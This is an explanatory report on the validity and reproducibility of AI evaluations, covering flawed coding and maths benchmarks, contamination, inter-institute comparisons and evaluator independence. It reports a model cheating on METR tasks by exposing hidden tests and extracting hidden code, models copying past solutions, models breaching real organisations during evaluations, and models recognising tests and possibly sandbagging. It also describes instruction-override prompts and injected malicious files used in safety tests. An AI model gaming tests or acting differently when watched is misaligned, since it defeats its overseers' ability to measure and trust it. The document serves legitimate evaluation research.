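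The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that models failed, and models are especially likely to fail flawed tasks. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. The tests for the 362 unaudited tasks may instead check too little, which would let a model pass with a wrong solution. An audit of failed tasks would usually miss this flaw.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew this advice in July after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.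 OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes. Copying may also explain some. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

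OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But it had itself recommended SWE-bench Pro, and it published examples of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified that any programmer can check.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and reviewed by expert mathematicians. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The reviews may have used different standards, but the large gap between the error rates suggests that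 the second reviewers had missed many errors.

Correcting FrontierMath's errors raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Recht and colleagues' new image test sets also changed the order of models less than their scores. A stable ranking doesn't help a developer who restricts any model above a fixed score.

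### Tasks that models had seen in training

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public code, which AI developers also use to train models. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original programmer's solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

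Faulty tasks can help auditors find contamination, because a model that has seen the solution can pass a test that is otherwise nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning recalled which version of the software had introduced it.

This evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from it. Measuring that gain requires new tasks of equal difficulty, and FrontierMath has a small set that could serve this purpose. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of its problems and can see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. An evaluator can compare a model's scores on those 50 and the other 250, but a score of 60% on 50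 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a large advantage on the 250 would be detectable.

### One model with three time horizons

A benchmark result can depend on the scoring rule even when the tasks are sound and the model hasn't seen them before. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

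GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

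| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three results come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model for finding an answer instead of working it out. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Any undetected cheating would inflate all three figures.

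METR considers none of the figures robust. It instead based its safety judgement, that the model was not far ahead of others, on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report, though METR states that their review did not change its conclusions.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Evaluators therefore need to verify the test environment itself. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises isolating this environment from live systems.

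### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested. It could behave well because it is being observed, deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or behave worse than usual because it treats a simulation as harmless.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked 12 models to tell which were which. The models' AUC, the measure used earlier for sepsis scores, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

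Earlier measurements also had two flaws. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, so a fixed set of questions underestimated some models. The source of the real conversations also mattered, because every classifying model was more likely to take a conversation for real use if a Claude model had written the replies. An evaluator who ignores this effect can rank the models in the wrong order.

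These results show what models can do when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside six models. A simple classifier could partly separate test questions from ordinary conversations using the models' internal activity, although differences in subject matter may have helped it. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would give one. An evaluator who searches only for remarks such as "this is a test" may therefore miss most cases of recognition.

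Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a finding by Knecht and others that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. This finding is somewhat reassuring, but may not apply to models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

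The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and others that is similar to planting faults to check other test methods. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This shows that evaluators can sometimes reveal hidden behaviour, but only if they have access to the model's internals. It doesn't show how often the method would work on a model that had learned such behaviour by itself.

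### Better benchmarks or trials in use

Designers can respond to these problems by building better benchmarks and publishing the argument for their validity. Bean and colleagues want them to include a completed checklist with each new benchmark and explain any steps they skipped. Desai and colleagues released their results, so a designer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and check whether its results resemble those from tests of the intended property. OpenAI calls for experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting public code. Keeping such tasks private would reduce contamination but also make it harder for outsiders to find the faulty ones.

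Evaluators can instead rely less on benchmarks and test each product where people will use it. Singapore AISI says standard benchmarks can be a starting point but are often not enough, because a model can do well on them and still fail once a company combines it with its own data, tools and filters. It advises evaluators to use the product as its users would. For a medical documentation system, for example, it recommends testing with summaries of real consultations instead of multiple-choice questions.

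These trials are hard to compare, as Singapore AISI acknowledges, and they still need a scoring rule. A language model that grades the results may share the biases of the system it is grading. Trials also take time, which outside evaluators often lack. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before release. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

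The better approach depends on the decision. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can try it on its own records, and would learn more from that than from any general benchmark. A developer who needs to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid can't test this on a real one, so they have to use substitute tasks and need evidence that success on those tasks predicts success in a real attack.

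## The same test run by different organisations

When a hospital tests a language model on its own records, the result depends on one team's prompts and scoring rules. The same is true of most results in the earlier sections. If a second team followed the same written method and got a much lower score, a buyer would want to know how much of the first score came from the model and how much from the team. Laboratories measure how much results depend on who runs the test with an inter-laboratory study, in which several laboratories test identical samples.

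### Repeatability and the differences between laboratories

ISO 5725 expresses repeatability and reproducibility as variances. A laboratory's own results vary with a repeatability variance σᵣ², and differences between laboratories add a variance σ_L². The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σᵣ²

Its square root, σ_R, describes the scatter that a customer would see after sending the same sample to laboratories chosen at random.

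Suppose four laboratories each measure the lead in the same water twice, in micrograms per litre.

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| B | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| C | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| D | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The organiser estimates σᵣ² by averaging the variances within the laboratories. Each pair of results differs by 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.2²/2, or 0.02. The variance of the four averages is 0.57. Each average comes from two results, so this figure includes half of the repeatability variance. The organiser subtracts that 0.01 and gets 0.56 for σ_L². Adding σᵣ² gives a reproducibility variance of 0.58.

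The standard deviation is therefore 0.14 within a laboratory and 0.76 across laboratories. Two results from one laboratory will differ by less than 0.4 about 95% of the time, while two results from different laboratories can be 2 apart. Laboratory B could repeat its test many times without noticing that its results are low. Four laboratories give only a rough estimate of σ_L, so real studies often use 8 to 15.

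Neither variance includes an error that all the laboratories share. If they all calibrated their instruments with the same faulty reference sample, they would agree closely on a wrong value.

In a test of a language model, σᵣ comes mostly from the model's random choice of words, and the testing team can make it very small by switching most of that randomness off. The effects of the team's choices and mistakes go into σ_L, which the team cannot estimate by rerunning its own script.

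### Three institutes and one mathematics test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Before its first meeting, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each separately tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. Two of their tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions that can't be answered from the text. The results below come from the network's report (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), except for the standard deviations, which are calculated from its figures.

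| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt used for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 | |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet their first results differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to output parsing, the step in which a script extracts the final number from the model's text. If the limit cuts an answer off before its last line, the script may find no number or pick up one from the middle of the calculation. The correction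 changed how about 83 of the 1,319 answers in Singapore's test were marked.

Three results are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the first standard deviation runs from about 1.8 to 21 points, and for the second from about 0.5 to 5.5. The cause of the fall in spread is still clear, because the institutes found the faulty step.

The standard deviation of 3.4 points, not the lower figure, measures the method's reproducibility, because an inter-laboratory study uses the results that laboratories obtain from the written instructions before they have compared them. A company that hired only one of these institutes would have received a result that had not been checked against the others.

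The UK and US institutes reported error bars of ±0.6 and ±0.5 points. These match one standard error for accuracy on similar questions in general, so they can't explain a gap between institutes that asked the same 1,319 questions. After the correction, Singapore and the US were about three questions apart, and the UK was about 21 questions below the US. Singapore and the US used the same eight worked examples, so the UK's examples may explain its remaining gap.

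### Errors and legitimate choices

For SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts to find out how much this affected the score. The US team spent extra time improving its prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. SQuAD2.0 awards partial credit for answers that share words with the answer key. If the key is "10th century" and the model answers "early 10th century", two of the answer's three words are correct and none is missing, so the score is the harmonic mean of 2/3 and 1, or 0.8. Detailed instructions to answer briefly can therefore raise a model's score even if it understands the text no better.

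A team should correct an error that makes its score wrong for the property it meant to measure, but a different prompt changes which property the test measures. The US score is closer to what the model can do with a skilled user, and the UK score is closer to what it does for someone who simply asks. The average of the three scores, 77.8, doesn't measure the model's performance in any set-up that anyone used. To reconcile their results, the institutes reported how the score varied across prompting strategies and discussed the trade-offs between those strategies.

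Whether a setting is an error can depend on the purpose of the test. A short limit on answers is an error when testing whether the model can solve a problem, but a sound choice if a company will impose the same limit in its product. Evaluators can only tell the two cases apart if they wrote down their purpose beforehand, so the institutes suggested registering experiments in advance.

Debugging after a comparison is biased, because teams look hardest for mistakes when their results disagree and stop looking once the results agree. If all three institutes had made the same mistake on GSM8K, it would have gone uncorrected.

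### Ten languages, tested by one institute

The pilot also included a test in fourteen languages, which only the US institute ran. The model did much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The network concluded that native speakers should take part, and they did so in its next exercise, in February 2025.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes started with 699 English prompts and translated most of them into nine other languages. The prompts tested whether a model would help with violent or non-violent crime, privacy breaches or copyright violations, or would give in to attempts to override its instructions. Singapore then ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on all the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes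 judged the same answers in the languages they knew.

Human annotators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. In Korean, French and Farsi it was between 6.7% and 8.9%.

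Disagreements between the judge and the annotators usually came from answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One prompt was a question about how to run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the annotators did not.

The effect of such disagreements on the score depends on their direction. If the judge had been too lenient on every disputed Japanese answer, it would have overstated the model's safety by 18.9 points, more than the 10 to 15 points by which the weakest languages trailed English. If half the disagreements had gone each way, the score would have been correct even though many individual verdicts were wrong.

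The human verdicts have a similar weakness, because each institute annotated only one to three languages and most languages had few annotators. If the French annotators were stricter than the Korean ones, the model would look less safe in French than in Korean. To separate strictness from language, several groups would have to annotate the same answers. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which is reassuring, but that attribution also rests on the annotators' judgement.

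The right answer to a prompt can change even when the translation is perfect. Canada's institute annotated the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. An institute in another country could have marked the same answer differently, and both institutes could have been correct.

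The UK ran the cybersecurity part of the exercise after the institutes had agreed on the prompts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), having one institute run the tests saved the time spent reconciling results in the pilot. It also removed most of the information about σ_L, because one institute's parsing mistakes affect every language and there is no second score to reveal them. Australia and Japan did rerun the Mandarin and Japanese prompts on their own systems, which preserved a small part of the pilot's independent check.

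### Agents that act

In July 2025, the network turned to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts, one led by Singapore and the other by the UK.

Singapore's part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file that contained malicious instructions. A third group was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as sending a document to a contact when two contacts share a name. The tools were simulated, so the agent could not send real money or messages.

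The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. In the earlier exercise on conversations, the safe rate was above 60% in every language. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so they don't show how much riskier agents are. The pass rate also mixed safety with competence, because an agent that couldn't operate a tool failed even if the task was harmless but ambiguous. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed this way. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

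Two models served as judges this time. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives their average rates of disagreement with the human annotators as about 23% and 28%. The judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. The annotators counted this as partly carrying out the task, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. A judge that disagrees with the annotators on 23% of tasks, always by being more lenient, would raise a pass rate of 46% to 69%.

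However, the annotators' verdicts are not a certified reference value. The annotators disagreed about cases such as an agent that sends personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, a kind of overlap that the multilingual exercise mostly lacked.

Translation caused new faults. An agent's tools are programs, so if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the corresponding tool, the tool failed and the agent looked less capable in that language.

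In the UK's part of the testing, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models, E and F, on 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks. They started from the same settings, and each then changed different ones. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. Raising the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes, although Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark.

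Repeated attempts mattered much more. Each model tried every exercise ten times. On the easier benchmark, Model F solved 45 of the 79 exercises in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same with 39. If each exercise had been run only once, the results for about half of them would have depended on luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

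Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse at higher temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, while Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. The full report is probably correct, because it includes the curves and a plausible explanation. A laboratory that relied on the summary would then prepare for the wrong result.

The same temperature allowed much more randomness in Model E because Model F had two further settings that excluded unlikely words, while Model E had no such settings. This shows how hard it is to give two models equivalent settings.

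The exercise produced useful advice about settings but did not estimate reproducibility. The institutes' statistical model had terms for the benchmark, the task, the model being tested and the settings, but none for the institute that ran the test. Keller and colleagues use similar statistical models to divide the variance of benchmark results into components, and adding one for the institute would be a small change. Estimating that component would require several institutes to run the same tasks with the same settings.

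### What another team needs to know

The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring, and it builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to the same kind of test. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Unlike the TEVV-Athlon framework, which helps organisations design their own assessments, AI 800-2 covers one type of test that many organisations already run.

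The two documents agree on most points, but this is weak evidence that the advice is right, because they were not developed independently. NIST's AI centre founded the network and brought its own draft into the discussions (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

The network's guidance and the three exercises lead to a fairly definite list of what an evaluator has to fix and record.

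| Item | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Companies that host the same model may offer different capabilities, such as how much text it can take in |
| Quantisation | Storing the model's fitted values with fewer bits can change its answers |
| Sampling settings | The same temperature allowed more randomness in Model E than in Model F |
| Limits on text, messages and time | A limit on answer length contributed to the gap on GSM8K |
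| Prompts and worked examples | SQuAD2.0 scores differed by more than 9 points |
| Tools and test environment | Models E and F met software faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed |
| Scorer | A change of judge model, instructions or parsing script can change the verdict |
| Number of runs and how they are combined | A task solved in 20% of attempts counts as 0.2 on average, or as 0.89 if one success in ten is enough |
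| Exclusions | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 11 to 71 hours when it left out attempts to cheat |

The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. In the pilot, the institutes used such logs to find the cause of the gap between their GSM8K scores.

For results to be comparable, the guidance says that scoring must be the same for every model. Prompts may differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance. In that case, evaluators should adjust the prompts on one part of the benchmark and report the score on another. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final score.

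This protects against the reuse of test questions, but it makes the final score less precise on a small benchmark. With 200 questions, about 50 are left for the final score, and the margin of error for a score of 80% rises from 5.5 points to about 11. Two institutes that drew different sets of 50 could differ by 8 points for that reason alone, so the protocol should also specify which questions go in each set. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more.

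It advises evaluators to check that a model is running properly by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is a good way to find a badly configured model, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores differ will tend to reproduce the developer's mistakes. Checking a random sample of answers, whatever the score, would reduce that risk.

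The guidance leaves the interpretation of results to others, so it sets no threshold for when a difference between two institutes' scores is a concern. It also omits most of what is specific to agents, such as the design of their tools. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members intend to focus particularly on agents next.

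### Shared files and shared mistakes

A written protocol can still be open to interpretation. "Allow long answers" might mean 1,000 tokens to one team and 4,000 to another. A machine-readable specification avoids this by putting the settings in a file that the test software reads directly. VNN-COMP, a formal verification competition, works this way. Every solver reads the network from one standard type of file and the claim to be checked from another, so 13 solvers could attempt the same claims without their developers guessing what the organisers meant.

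Two free programs, Inspect from the UK institute and Moonshot from Singapore, do much of this work for language models. They send the questions to the model, record the answers and apply the scoring rule, and both include many benchmarks. The network advises evaluators to number each version of a test and record exactly which version of the code produced each result. A second institute can then rerun the test with a few commands.

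Such a rerun shows that the first institute reported its result honestly and completely. It gives little evidence that the scoring code is right, because a parsing mistake in a shared program gives every institute the same wrong score. σ_L then falls to almost zero while the error remains, as with the laboratories that shared a faulty reference sample. The institutes found the pilot's mistake partly because they had not all used the same set-up. They could keep this advantage by sharing software for most of the work and asking one team to write its own version from the protocol for a few hundred questions.

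Software can keep the wording of a rule identical across organisations, but it cannot resolve human annotators' disagreements about how to apply it. If a rule forbids answers that "encourage" a crime, people still have to decide whether a detailed factual description does so.

### Who runs the test

Governments and industries organise outside testing in several ways, which differ in how well they keep the questions secret, how easily others can check the result, and how much the tester depends on the company being tested.

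In central testing, one organisation runs everyone's systems on data that it keeps to itself. NIST has tested face-recognition software this way for many years. Developers send in their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers don't have. In July 2026 it launched a similar programme, AITE, for AI models that handle both images and text. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside experts can contribute data sets, and developers can submit models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the programme starts with few data sets.

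Central testing makes products easy to compare, because they all get the same questions and the same scorer. It gives no estimate of σ_L, because there is only one laboratory. Keeping the test secret is also harder than it was for face recognition. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there and rely on the developer's promise not to store them or train on them.

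Accredited laboratories spread the work over many organisations. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025, including the competence of its staff and the validity of its methods. Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends all of them the same sample and compares the results. It usually gives each laboratory a score

*z* = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ,

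where σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A *z* beyond 3 in either direction calls for action.

If the GSM8K pilot had been a proficiency test with an assigned value of 95.8 and a σ of 1 point, Singapore's first result would have had a *z* of −5.9 and the UK's a *z* of −1.0. Singapore would have learned about its fault before a customer relied on the score. An organiser could also send out a model with a planted fault, such as one trained to give dangerous advice in a single language, and count how many laboratories found it. The laboratories would need to be able to download the model, because a developer can change a model on its own servers between two tests.

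Accreditation doesn't make a bad method valid. If a benchmark called a bias test mostly measures reasoning, an accredited laboratory's results will still mostly measure reasoning, however precise they are.

Shared test facilities offer equipment and data that small companies can't afford, such as a test track or a hospital's records. The EU helps fund these facilities for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. However, results from the same track with the same instruments do not confirm one another.

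Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's company. They can examine a model before its release, look at its internal activity, and ask the engineers how they built the test environment. An outside laboratory that can only send the model questions over the internet can do none of these things. But embedded evaluators depend on the developer for every result, and no one else can repeat their work without the same access.

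### Secret questions and open replication

Researchers can check a published test. Engineers found what was wrong with the flawed tasks in two well-known coding benchmarks by reading them. But once a test is public, developers may train models on it, which causes the contamination described earlier, and a test about weapons could teach its readers something dangerous.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article by the Canadian institute published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues that evaluators should share information by default but withhold dangerous data, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and part of every test set. The withheld part has to be large because a developer can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, but how large it should be is still disputed.

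In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses that it developed with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the data stay hidden so that models can't learn them. The best models were about 67% accurate. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but experts also wrote and reviewed those in FrontierMath, and later reviews still found many errors there. Readers of the DualChem results can't check for similar errors because they can't see the questions.

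The Canadian article distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, what they can tell trusted bodies such as other government institutes, and what they can tell the developer. This suggests a partial solution in which two institutes share the hidden questions, run the test independently, and publish both scores with a description of the questions and a few invented examples. The public would learn how reproducible the score is without seeing the hidden questions. The second institute could also have its own experts answer a sample of the questions, which might reveal errors in the answer key. The public would still have to trust both institutes, and each additional institute that holds the questions would make a leak more likely.

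### Access without independence

Agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence if both depend on the same company or on each other. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers. They must be able to run and repeat the tests. They must also have the means to continue testing as new models appear.

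Adan and colleagues applied this standard to the network's exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, translated the test into Kiswahili and annotated the answers, but the published records don't show it running a model in any exercise. They don't show Canada's institute running one either, so a lack of national wealth can't fully explain this. The records also can't show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

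The division of work affects reproducibility whatever the reason for it, because an institute that has never run the test cannot discover that the leader's script misread an answer. In the agent exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could correct verdicts on Kiswahili answers, but it used the leader's scoring rules, and India had no institute in the network.

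The researchers also examined twelve African evaluation projects. African teams that designed the test but relied on others for computing or access to models were at most partly independent. One benchmark, Uhura, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. Only two projects were highly independent, and both controlled their own resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run tests. One of the two projects used a university's own hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding, so small-scale independence need not be expensive.

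Money doesn't solve the problem for the most capable models, because only the developer can grant access to them. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, and a less established evaluator might soften a finding to secure access to the next model. A contract can reduce the pressure if it guarantees access for several years and lets the evaluator publish everything except a short, agreed list of secrets. A softened finding is also easier to notice if a second evaluator gets the same terms and neither sees the other's results before publishing.
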